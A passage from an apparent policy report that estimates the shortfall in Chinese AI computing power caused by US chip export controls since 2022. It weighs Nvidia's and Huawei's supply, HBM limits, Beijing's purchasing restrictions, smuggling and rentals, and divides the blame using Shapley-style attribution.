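IFP's claim holds in the top row, where Nvidia has too few chips to meet Chinese demand. In the bottom row, Nvidia has 90% of the market, as it did before the controls, and Chinese designers lose almost two-thirds of their sales even though their factories could have made the chips. The claim is therefore much stronger for new sales in 2026, when Nvidia's supply is tight, than for the whole period since 2022.

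Prices also suggest that Nvidia would have taken many of Huawei's customers. A 910B cost about $16,000, according to Epoch AI, or about $42,000 per H100e. That was far less than the H20, at about $77,000 per H100e, but about 70% more than an H100, at $25,000. The controls made Huawei's chip the best source of processing speed that Chinese companies could legally buy in quantity. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50% by May 2025, according to Jensen Huang.

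The large platforms would probably have switched to Nvidia chips first. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says that Chinese chips are not yet plentiful or powerful enough for companies building large models, while smaller companies with less urgent needs are moving to them. Nvidia would have displaced few Chinese chips in training before 2024. Epoch AI found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips.

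If Nvidia had kept 90% of the market and sold the 2.7 million H100e projected at a constant 20% share, only 0.3 million would have been left for everyone else. Chinese developers would then have about 0.6 million H100e less computing power from Chinese-made chips than they do now. This is close to an upper limit, because Huawei's chips have improved since 2022 and some state-owned buyers would have chosen them anyway. The lower limit is zero, if IFP is right. A reduction of about 0.3 million H100e, a third of the present stock of Chinese-made chips, seems a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence doesn't rule out either limit.

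Each H100e of displaced Chinese-made chips lowers the shortfall by one H100e. It lowers the shortfall in training capacity by less, because an H100e from Huawei provides less training capacity than an H100e from Nvidia.

Fewer customers could also have slowed Huawei's later progress. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers who use Ascend chips find faults in the software, which Huawei can then fix. Without the controls, more of these developers would have stayed with CUDA.

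### If China could also buy tools and memory

The smallest change beyond unrestricted chip sales is to let Huawei buy as much HBM as it wants. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could then have shipped 1,175,000 Ascend chips in 2025 instead of 805,000. The extra chips equal about 0.28 million H100e, roughly the amount of Chinese-made computing power that Nvidia's sales would have displaced in the middle estimate. Up to the end of 2025, the controls' limits on Huawei's HBM supply could therefore have nearly cancelled out the benefit Chinese chipmakers got from reduced competition with Nvidia.

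The estimate for 2026 is far larger. With enough HBM for every die, production would rise from 300,000 chips to more than 5 million 910Cs, or about 3.8 million H100e. The 300,000 figure has already proved too low, because Huawei found more foreign memory and designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. But making 5 million 910Cs would require an implausible amount of memory. At eight stacks per chip, they would need 40 million stacks, while Nvidia's entire output in fiscal 2026 used roughly 30 million. Huawei's older stacks each hold less, so the two totals would be similar in gigabytes.

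SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could not have supplied that much extra memory in 2026 without taking much of it from other customers. Still, 10 million stacks would have been enough for 1.25 million more 910Cs, or almost 1 million H100e, which is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, makes a much bigger claim in AI Frontiers, the source of the scenario in which SMIC gets its first extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2019. He expects that the Chinese government would then have paid for a large expansion, and that SMIC would have overtaken Samsung and Intel to rank second to TSMC in advanced AI chips. He also expects that better tools would have helped CXMT make modern HBM, and that Western companies would have invested less because they expected SMIC to drive down profits.

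The first delivery is the best-supported part of this argument. Large state investment is also likely, given how much Beijing spends on chipmaking now. It is much less certain that SMIC could have used the machines for high-volume production. SemiAnalysis compared a processor core in a Huawei phone chip, which SMIC made with a 7-nanometre process and no EUV machines, with the same core in a Qualcomm chip from Samsung's 4-nanometre process. Performance and power use were about equal. SMIC's engineers are clearly capable, so SMIC could plausibly have overtaken Samsung. But Samsung did poorly even with EUV machines, so having them does not guarantee a good process.

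SMIC might also have ranked second while making few chips, because TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers and a company could rank second with less than a tenth of the total. For Miller's forecast of a close second to hold, SMIC would need to grow many times larger than today's runners-up within about six years, and a new factory takes three to five years to build and bring to full output.

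The weakest step is probably the assumption that SMIC would have had Huawei's orders. In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors, and TSMC made the processors for both, according to CSIS. Huawei moved to SMIC because the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Without that restriction, Huawei would have had little reason to leave TSMC, the better manufacturer, and SMIC would have lacked one of its most important customers.

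Buyers' budgets would also have limited how much SMIC's extra Ascends added to China's total compute. Many of them would have replaced Nvidia chips, so the total would have risen mainly to the extent that competition lowered chip prices or the extra supply eased a shortage.

### Why the starting date matters

Removing every control introduced since October 2022 would still leave Huawei without access to TSMC's factories and SMIC without EUV machines, because those restrictions are older. The result therefore depends on when the scenario begins.

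| Rules removed | Huawei can use TSMC | Other Chinese AI chip designers can use TSMC | SMIC can buy EUV machines | Huawei can buy HBM freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales since October 2022 | No | No | No | No |
| All controls since October 2022 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| All controls since 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scenario in the second row would have helped Huawei's Chinese rivals most. In 2022 Biren, a Shanghai start-up, designed a chip called the BR100 that had a slightly higher rated speed than the H100, according to Epoch AI. Restrictions on TSMC's production kept it off the market. Huawei would have gained memory but would still have depended on SMIC's 7-nanometre process for dies, apart from those it obtained illicitly from TSMC.

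Much more changes if the counterfactual starts in 2018. Huawei was slightly ahead of Qualcomm in chip design before it lost access to TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis. Its Ascend 910A of 2019 had about twice the rated 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100. With continued access to TSMC, Huawei could probably have kept making competitive accelerators without SMIC.

Without the controls, each Ascend that Huawei sold would have added fewer than one chip to the world's supply, because TSMC would have made the Ascends with the same scarce packaging that Nvidia needed, at least from 2023. A fast chip was also not enough to win the Chinese market. Huawei's Ascend 910A had been on sale for about three years before the controls, and Nvidia still had 90% of the market.

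The older restrictions also affect how much of the shortfall to attribute to the 2022 controls. Counting SMIC's lack of EUV machines as an effect of the October 2022 rules treats a decision made three years earlier as part of them, but an estimate that leaves it out measures only part of American policy's effect on Chinese chipmaking.

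## Beijing's own limits on buying American chips

The Chinese government has also kept American accelerators out of the country. In 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to determine how many H200s Chinese companies received. If Beijing would have set the same limits without US controls, the chips it kept out should not count toward the shortfall caused by those controls.

Most of the evidence comes from press reports, because Chinese officials usually give companies private instructions instead of publishing a rule.

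| Date | What the government wanted | Who it covered | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 70% of core components and basic materials made in China by 2025 | Manufacturing in general | Published target |
| 2019 | No foreign computers or software within three years | Government offices and public institutions | Unpublished order |
| September 2022 | No foreign software by 2027 | State-owned companies | Unpublished order |
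| September 2024 | Fewer H20 purchases | AI companies | Informal guidance |
| August 2025 | No H20s, especially for government work | Large internet companies and others | Informal guidance |
| September 2025 | No tests or orders of the RTX 6000D | Large internet companies | Private instruction |
| November 2025 | Only Chinese AI chips | Data centres with state funding | Unpublished guidance |
| January 2026 | No H200 imports | Customs agents | Private instruction |
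| July 2026 | A limited number of H200s | AI companies that apply | Case-by-case approval |
| September 2026 | Purchases of the RTX PRO 5500 | Large internet companies | Stated intention to approve |

### Targets before the controls

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. It did not require private companies to buy Chinese accelerators.

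The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that Beijing had ordered government offices and public institutions to replace foreign computer equipment and software within three years. In September 2022, a month before the US controls, a later order known as Document 79 told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. The Wall Street Journal revealed that order in 2024.

These policies had little visible effect on accelerator purchases. While the 2015 and 2019 targets were in force, Chinese customers bought almost 200,000 A100s and Nvidia's revenue from China nearly doubled in a single year. Nvidia still had 90% of the market.

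### Pressure against the H20 and RTX 6000D

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying H20s. The guidance had little effect. Nvidia delivered about 1.1 million H20s in the year to January 2025, and the large platforms then ordered over a million more.

The pressure grew much stronger in the summer of 2025. On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington promised to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator announced the meeting publicly but did not ban anything. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D.

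IFP describes these measures as import bans, which is a fair summary of their effect, but no ministry published a ban at the time. Beijing does sometimes publish such bans, as in May 2023, when the same regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory from the American company Micron.

Beijing prevented the sale of roughly 780,000 H20s at most, or about 117,000 H100e, between August 2025 and January 2026. This assumes Chinese companies would have bought 130,000 chips a month, the earlier estimate of normal demand. The real number was probably lower, because Nvidia had written off much of its H20 stock after the April ban and would have needed time to restart production.

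The RTX 6000D is weaker evidence of Beijing's influence. Chinese companies showed little interest in the card because they hoped Washington would soon allow something better, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Many also thought it was too expensive. Nvidia might have sold few of them even if the regulator had done nothing.

### State-funded data centres

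Rules for public projects are stricter. In 2024, Shanghai set a target for more than 50% of the computing and storage chips in its AI data centres to be Chinese by 2025. The South China Morning Post reported in August 2025 that the requirement now applied to publicly owned computing centres across the country.

Reuters reported a much tougher policy that November. New data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The guidance did not cover data centres that companies such as ByteDance built entirely with their own money.

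How much of Chinese demand this affects is unclear, because local governments publish little about the data centres they fund. The public sector does not seem to face a complete ban, though. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result from 21 October that lists two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each.

In November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, a state institution, had bought several H200s. The spokesperson did not know about the purchase and criticised American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The reported purchase of a few cards for university researchers is weak evidence of what officials would allow in a large state-funded data centre.

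### H200 imports in 2026

The H200 is the best test of Beijing's limits because Washington has been willing to license it since 15 January 2026. Reuters reported the same week that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted.

The position then seemed to change several times, and announced approvals were a poor guide to deliveries. According to IFP, Jensen Huang said in mid-March that Nvidia would restart H200 production because it had secured approvals from China. But in May, Colette Kress said the H200 had brought in no revenue from China and that Nvidia was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country", according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

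In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, less than half of what companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). AsiaOne reported that officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and give priority to Chinese chips for running models. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the purchases as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training compute while China still aimed for self-sufficiency.

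ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Hong Kong was the obvious place to put the chips but lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware).

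| | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders | More than 2 million |
| Maximum exports under the US rule | 787,000–1 million |
| In Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval | About 600,000 |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered | 40,000–90,000 |

The figure for the US maximum is IFP's estimate. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the maximum at about 890,000 chips. By that estimate, Chinese companies received only 4 to 10% of the H200s the US rule could have allowed, which is 800,000 to 850,000 fewer than the maximum.

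Beijing was probably responsible for most of that difference, but Washington also caused some delay by approving buyers one by one over several months. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By July, with around ten Chinese buyers approved, Kessler told Congress that the number of chips shipped was still "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

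The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong give a more cautious estimate, because they reportedly lacked only Beijing's approval. That figure is doubtful, since it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If it is right, Beijing kept out at least 600,000 H100e.

Nvidia decided in November to stop shipping H200s to China, which makes the most recent weeks harder to interpret. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. Beijing had still not approved large imports, but Nvidia was also under intense scrutiny in Washington over smuggling.

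Beijing has been more open to the RTX PRO 5500, the workstation card that needs no US licence. In September the industry ministry asked companies how many they wanted and told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). As of early December, Chinese policy is to ration American chips, limiting the H200 more tightly than the weaker RTX PRO 5500.

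### Whether the controls caused the restrictions

IFP argued in December 2025 that Beijing would keep requiring some buyers to use Chinese chips whatever the United States did. If so, many of Beijing's restrictions would have existed without US export controls. But American rules may have caused most of them by showing Chinese officials that Washington could cut off supply at any time.

Before October 2022, Beijing let private companies buy as many A100s as they liked, although it had wanted to replace foreign technology for years. It did not limit imports to protect Huawei's accelerators, even though Nvidia dominated the market. This makes it harder to argue that self-reliance alone explains the later restrictions.

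The following two years are just as hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing was simply reacting to the controls. The first US rules should have convinced officials that American supply was unreliable, but there were no reports of Beijing blocking the A800 or H800. The large platforms openly ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023. Even after Washington banned the A800 and H800 that October, Beijing only advised companies to buy fewer H20s.

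By 2025 Huawei was selling hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, so officials could restrict Nvidia's chips and companies would still have an alternative. The Micron ban follows the same pattern, since Chinese buyers could get memory from Samsung and SK Hynix instead.

Beijing also took its strongest measures just after Washington loosened its rules in July 2025 and January 2026. This timing fits a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers, which would have lost some customers to a new supply of Nvidia chips. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials worried that large imports of American processors would hold back the domestic industry, and they also cited cybersecurity.

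But the controls had influenced these motives. Washington had abruptly stopped H20 shipments in April 2025, so Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that renewed supply would last. When the internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had also taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Huawei had gained many of its customers because Nvidia's best chips were unavailable.

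Beijing's behaviour was hard to predict. IFP expected the H200 to sell well in China because the country had no comparable chip and had not restricted the H200, but Chinese customs officials blocked it about a month later.

Since then, Beijing has changed its limits in response to shortages at home as well as to American policy. It eased them in July and September 2026, when Chinese companies badly needed compute. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Chinese government threatened countermeasures after the US restricted rentals in November, but the government's statement announced no new limit on buying chips. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to continue its push for self-reliance, which suggests that lifting the US controls now would not quickly end Beijing's own restrictions.

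The timing suggests that US export controls led to some of Beijing's limits but not all of them. Beijing would probably have restricted state-funded data centres eventually even without the controls, because in 2019 it had already told public institutions to replace foreign computers. That order came after the United States had acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, but those actions would still have happened in a scenario that removes only the rules since October 2022. The limits on private companies look much more like a consequence of the controls, at least through 2025, because nothing similar had existed before and the most severe limits followed the H20 ban.

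### One year's purchases both ways

If Beijing imposed its restrictions in response to the US controls, then without those controls only demand, budgets and supply would have limited purchases. If the restrictions were independent of the controls, they would have limited purchases too. The difference matters especially for Nvidia's fiscal 2026 (February 2025 to January 2026), because Beijing's stronger measures began halfway through that year.

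The middle budget estimate for that year was enough for 1.2 million H100e. Suppose companies would have bought half in each six-month period:

purchases = 0.6 million + 0.6 million × share Beijing allows

| Beijing's limits without US controls | First half (million H100e) | Second half | Year | Minus actual legal purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Only on state-funded data centres | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
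| On all buyers | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The middle row is based on a guess that state-funded data centres would have accounted for a fifth of purchases. The bottom row is based on Beijing letting in 10% of the chips, the most generous reading of the H200 figures. The last column subtracts the roughly 400,000 H20s that Nvidia sold in China that year, equivalent to about 0.06 million H100e.

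The two extremes differ by 0.54 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's corrected estimate of all smuggled compute. Nvidia's sales grew during the year, so an even split probably understates second-half sales and therefore the difference. The middle row is the most plausible because it includes the longest-standing restrictions, and its result is close to the one with no restrictions.

The assumption about what Beijing would have done without the controls hardly affects estimates for earlier years, because its guidance before August 2025 had so little effect on purchases. It matters far more for any estimate that runs to the end of 2026. Chinese companies' estimated budget for 2026 would have bought 2.8 million H100e at 2025 prices, but only 0.28 million would have arrived if Beijing had admitted a tenth of that amount.

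Chinese developers can also use chips installed outside mainland China. Without the US controls, ByteDance could have bought the chips Beijing refused and installed them in its data centres in Malaysia. Beijing appears to tolerate this, since it let companies keep H200s outside the mainland and its commerce ministry objected when Washington restricted rentals abroad. If companies had installed half of the refused chips in other countries, Beijing's strictest limits would have deprived them of 0.27 million H100e in fiscal 2026 instead of 0.54 million.

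## Combining the estimates and dividing up the shortfall

By the end of 2025, the controls had probably reduced Chinese developers' computing power by about 0.6 million H100e, equal to a fifth of what they actually held. Plausible figures run from almost nothing to 2.4 million. These are this report's own calculations. They include only purchases since October 2022, because earlier ones would have been the same without the controls, and they treat each of Nvidia's fiscal years as the calendar year it mostly covers.

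### The lowest limit in each year

The next table shows the middle case for purchases of American chips without the US controls, in millions of H100e.

| Period | Wanted | Funded | Allocated by Nvidia | Allowed by Beijing | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022–December 2023 | 0.3 | At least 0.2 | 0.2 | No limit | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | No limit | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 1.35 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
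| 2026 | More than 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first row is the most reliable because it needs the least guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.2 million H100e in those fifteen months. From January to September 2023, A800s and H800s made up 19% of the compute Nvidia sold. Chinese companies wanted, paid for and received those chips, so the 19% already reflects all of the limits. The same share of the whole period's sales comes to 0.2 million H100e.

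China's share of the compute then fell to 5% in the last quarter of 2023 and 4% in 2024. Its share of Nvidia's AI chip revenue fell much less, since H20s brought in about 13% of that revenue while they were on sale, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese companies' actual spending in 2024 is a good guide to what they could afford that year. At Epoch AI's prices, they bought $11.6 billion of H20s and $7 billion of Huawei chips. The same money would have bought 0.55 million H100e at Nvidia's average price that year, about $34,000 per H100e including networking. Adding the money spent on smuggled chips brings the total to at least 0.6 million H100e. Nvidia could have made that many with the capacity it used for H20s.

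The budget for 2025 is the midpoint of the earlier range of 1.1 to 1.6 million. Actual spending gives a similar answer:

| Chinese spending on accelerators in 2025 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| H20s | 6.4 |
| Huawei chips | 7.5 |
| Other Chinese chips | about 3.7 |
| Smuggled chips | 13–17 |
| Total | 31–35 |

The estimate of spending on smuggled chips starts from the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled that year. It assumes a manufacturer's price of $18,000 per H100e and a resale price 1.5 to 2 times as high. If nine-tenths of total chip spending had gone to Nvidia, as it did before the controls, that money would have bought 1.2 to 1.4 million H100e.

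Before accounting for Beijing's rules, money is the lowest limit in 2025 and 2026. The middle case assumes that Beijing would have kept American chips out of state-funded data centres from mid-2025 but let private companies buy what they liked. Including AMD's chips hardly changes the result, because companies on a fixed budget would have bought them instead of some of Nvidia's.

### Low, middle and high estimates

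The full calculation adds Chinese-made and rented compute to these purchases, then subtracts what Chinese developers actually hold. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips bought, October 2022–December 2023 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| American chips bought, 2024 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| American chips bought, 2025 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
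| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total without the controls, end of 2025** | **2.8** | **3.6** | **5.1** |
| Total actually held | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| **Shortfall, end of 2025** | **None** | **0.6** | **2.4** |
| American chips bought, 2026 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Minus chips imported or smuggled in 2026 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Shortfall, end of 2026** | **None** | **1.9** | **6.1** |

The low case assumes that budgets would have been small and that Beijing would have restricted all buyers from mid-2025 even without the US controls. For 2024 it counts only the 0.34 million H100e that the money spent on H20s would have bought. The high case assumes that Beijing would have imposed no restrictions and that Chinese companies would have bought about a quarter of Nvidia's output in 2024 and 2025.

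Chinese developers actually held 0.4 million H100e of legal imports, 0.9 million of Chinese-made chips, 1.0 million of rented compute, and the smuggled chips. The low and middle cases use Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e, and the high case uses the corrected ChinaTalk figure of about 415,000.

Nvidia's sales displace 0.3 million H100e of Chinese-made chips in the middle case and none in the other two. Nvidia sells too little in the low case to displace Huawei's chips, and buyers in the high case have enough money for both companies' chips.

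Rented compute is the same with and without the controls, even though the earlier formula for the shortfall subtracted any rentals that purchases would have replaced. That subtraction is correct if the projected purchases cover everything companies wanted. But capital spending limits most of the purchases here, and companies pay rent out of a separate budget, which they could have spent on chips if they had stopped renting.

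Tencent's deal in Japan suggests that Chinese developers would have ended up with about as much compute if they had bought chips instead of renting them. Tencent is paying $1.2 billion for access to 37,500 H100e, or $32,000 each. Buying them would have cost about $22,500 each including networking, which leaves $9,500 each for the building and electricity. Tencent would have needed the money sooner, though, because buyers pay for chips up front.

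China's share of Nvidia's sales provides a check on the middle case. Nvidia sold about 13 million H100e from October 2022 to the end of 2025. Chinese developers can use about 2.1 million of them, or 16%, including smuggled and rented chips. In the middle case, they would have had 3.0 million without controls, or 23%, which is within the 20–25% range that Nvidia's finance chief gave for China's share of data-centre revenue.

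This check also gives little or no shortfall if China's earlier share was lower. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought 10 to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the controls. With 15% of later sales, Chinese developers would have had slightly less Nvidia compute than they have now. They have kept much of their earlier share, but a large part of that compute is in other countries or was smuggled in at high prices.

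No one seems to have published a retrospective estimate of the same quantity. The closest is the CSIS argument that China might already lead in AI if there had been no controls. If leading requires as much compute as the United States has, that argument implies a minimum shortfall. The five largest US hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. To match them, China would have needed another 5.5 million, more than twice the high case, even if every extra chip had been diverted from American orders.

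The 2026 figures are much rougher. Chinese budgets for the year are still forecasts, the estimate of smuggled chips relies on suspicious server trade, and the high case assumes 2025 prices. In the low case, the calculation gives a negative number for both years. The table shows this as no shortfall because, without the controls, companies could still have done most of what they actually did, so they probably would not have ended up with less computing power.

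### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time in the middle case gives the following results for the end of 2025. Negative numbers mean Chinese developers hold more computing power than they would have without the controls.

| Input | Range tried (million H100e) | Shortfall (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought in 2025 | 0.4 to 2.1 | −0.2 to 1.5 |
| Smuggled chips | 1.6 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 1.0 |
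| Rentals replaced by purchases already counted | 1.0 to 0 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| Chinese-made chips displaced by Nvidia | 0.6 to 0 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

Purchases in 2025 matter most, because Nvidia sold more compute that year than in all previous years combined. In the 2025 row, the budget makes more difference than Beijing's rules do.

The smuggling range is almost as wide, but its upper end probably exaggerates the effect. If Chinese buyers did smuggle 1.6 million H100e at inflated prices, they had far more money than the middle case assumes and would have bought more chips without the controls. The middle case's errors on smuggling and on those purchases would then partly cancel out.

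For 2026, Beijing's rules matter about as much as money, since its strictest limits would have kept out most of what companies could afford.

### IFP's forecast for 2026

Published models mostly look forward and report the US–China gap. The best known is IFP's, from October 2025, which compares how much newly made compute each country would acquire in 2026. It counts in B300 equivalents, after Nvidia's best chip at the time, and makes three main assumptions:

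- American companies design 6.89 million B300 equivalents of chips that year, of which Nvidia accounts for 4.34 million.
- Chinese companies make 167,000.
- The United States gets three-quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, and its partners get the rest.

With no exports and no smuggling, the US advantage is:

6.89 × 0.75 ÷ 0.167 = 31

If China buys chips equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output, it gains 1.13 million B300 equivalents. With elastic supply, the United States still gets 5.17 million and the advantage falls to 4.0:

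5.17 ÷ (0.167 + 1.13) = 4.0

The figure of 31 depends heavily on there being no smuggling. If Chinese buyers smuggle just 4% of American output, the advantage drops to 11.7, because 4% of American production is more than everything China makes. At the other extreme, China ends up ahead by a factor of 1.1 if it accounts for 45% of the revenue of the whole American AI chip industry, including companies such as Google that have mostly kept their chips for their own use.

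The estimates also depend on the unit used. IFP counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s, partly because it can do very fast 4-bit arithmetic. For 8-bit arithmetic, it is worth about 2.5 H100s. In December 2025, IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the American advantage would be 21-fold if American developers use 8-bit arithmetic and 49-fold if they use 4-bit. Unlimited H200 exports would reduce it to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold.

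Newer production figures give almost the same result at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI now expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei 0.88 million. Scaling these figures up to include other chip designers, as IFP did, gives about 27 million H100e for the United States and 1.3 million for China, a 21-fold US advantage.

The model does not account for whether Chinese companies could pay for the chips. IFP expected the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip with half the B300's performance, to cost about $22,500. At that price, buying 26% of Nvidia's planned output in B30As would have cost $51 billion, which is less than the estimated $63 billion that Chinese companies had for accelerators in 2026. Buying 45%, as in IFP's baseline export scenario, would have cost $88 billion, which exceeds that estimate.

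### Rhodium Group's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group's ratios are lower than IFP's because Rhodium counts the stock of compute, including what Chinese companies rent, instead of one year's new chips.

| Scenario | US–China ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington lets Chinese companies rent through US hyperscalers | 7 | 5, or 3 if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
| Washington cuts off remote access, smuggling and H200 licences | 12, instead of 6 | 17, or 5 if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |

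By 2030, Chinese chip production matters more than enforcement. With the cutoff in place, the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending on how many chips China makes. McGuire gives a reason to expect the higher end, calculating that even if Huawei made 4 million AI chips in 2027, it would produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia. But that calculation covers only 2027, and Chinese memory production could grow a great deal by 2030.

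Neither model measures the shortfall since 2022. Subtracting 4 from 31 does not give the effect of the controls, because 31 is the figure for a perfect ban, which has never existed, and 4 is the figure for a policy starting in 2026. The useful number in IFP's model is the 1.13 million B300 equivalents that China would have gained, or about 2.8 million H100e at 8 bits. That is between the middle and high cases for 2026 purchases, but it leaves out the three previous years. Both of Rhodium's scenarios start from holdings that the controls have already reduced, so neither shows what China would have had without the controls.

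The two quantities can also differ greatly in size. At the end of 2025, American hyperscalers had about 14 million H100e and Chinese developers had about 3.0 million, a ratio of 4.7. (IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputers at about fivefold in October 2025.) Most of this gap would have existed without the controls. Chinese developers would have had 3.6 million H100e in the middle case, for a ratio of 3.9, and even in the high case the ratio would have been 2.7.

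### Dividing the blame when the lowest limit decides

When purchases depend on the lowest of several limits, there is no single way to divide China's disadvantage between the export controls and a lack of money.

In an invented example, the controls permit purchases of 0.3 million H100e, Chinese companies have the money for 1.5 million, and matching the United States would take 3 million. Removing the controls alone raises purchases from 0.3 to 1.5 million, a gain of 1.2 million. Giving the companies more money while the controls stay in place adds nothing. Doing both adds 2.7 million.

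Removing one limit at a time therefore attributes 1.2 million of the shortfall to the controls and none to money. The other 1.5 million is left unexplained, because recovering it requires removing both limits. Starting from a world with neither limit and adding one at a time overcounts instead. The controls alone would reduce the total by 2.7 million and limited money alone would reduce it by 1.5 million, which adds up to 4.2 million, although only 2.7 million is missing.

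The Shapley method, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the limits could be removed:

| Order | Gain from removing controls | Gain from adding money |
|---|---|---|
| Controls first | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Money first | 2.7 million | 0 |
| Average | 1.95 million | 0.75 million |

The averages always add up to the total, here 2.7 million. The controls get 72% of the blame and money gets 28%.

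A simpler method gives the same result. Between 0.3 and 1.5 million, only the controls hold purchases back, so they account for all of that 1.2 million. Between 1.5 and 3 million, both limits hold purchases back, so each accounts for half of that 1.5 million. With more than two limits, the method splits each slice of missing compute equally among all the limits that would block it.

The one-at-a-time test suits the shortfall, which is by definition the difference if the controls alone had never existed. In the example the shortfall is 1.2 million, all of it due to the controls, and money affects it only by keeping it from being larger. The Shapley method is more useful for the US–China gap, which has several causes and no obvious order in which to remove them. But its equal split is a convention about fairness and cannot show which limit governments or companies would really have removed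 first.

### The two methods in 2026

In 2026 there were three limits on legal purchases of Nvidia chips:

- Beijing let in about 0.1 million H100e, rounding up the number of H200s delivered.
- The US rule capped exports at about 0.9 million, using IAPS's estimate.
- Companies had the money for about 2.5 million.

To match American purchases of Nvidia chips, China would have had to buy about 10 million H100e, assuming that Nvidia makes 23 million and that the United States gets three-quarters of whatever China doesn't buy.

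The next table divides the missing purchases, in millions of H100e. The middle column includes only what Chinese companies could afford, which is the most that removing both governments' rules could have added. The last column includes everything China would have needed to match the United States.

| Cause | One at a time | Shapley, up to the budget | Shapley, up to the US level |
|---|---|---|---|
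| US controls | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Beijing's purchasing rules | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Capital | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total assigned | 0.8 | 2.4 | 9.9 |

Removing one country's restrictions at a time gives the same result for both totals. Removing the US controls adds nothing, because Beijing still lets in only 0.1 million H100e. Removing Beijing's rules adds 0.8 million H100e before the US cap stops further purchases. In the last column, the US controls account for a third of the shortfall, even though the policies and purchases are the same.

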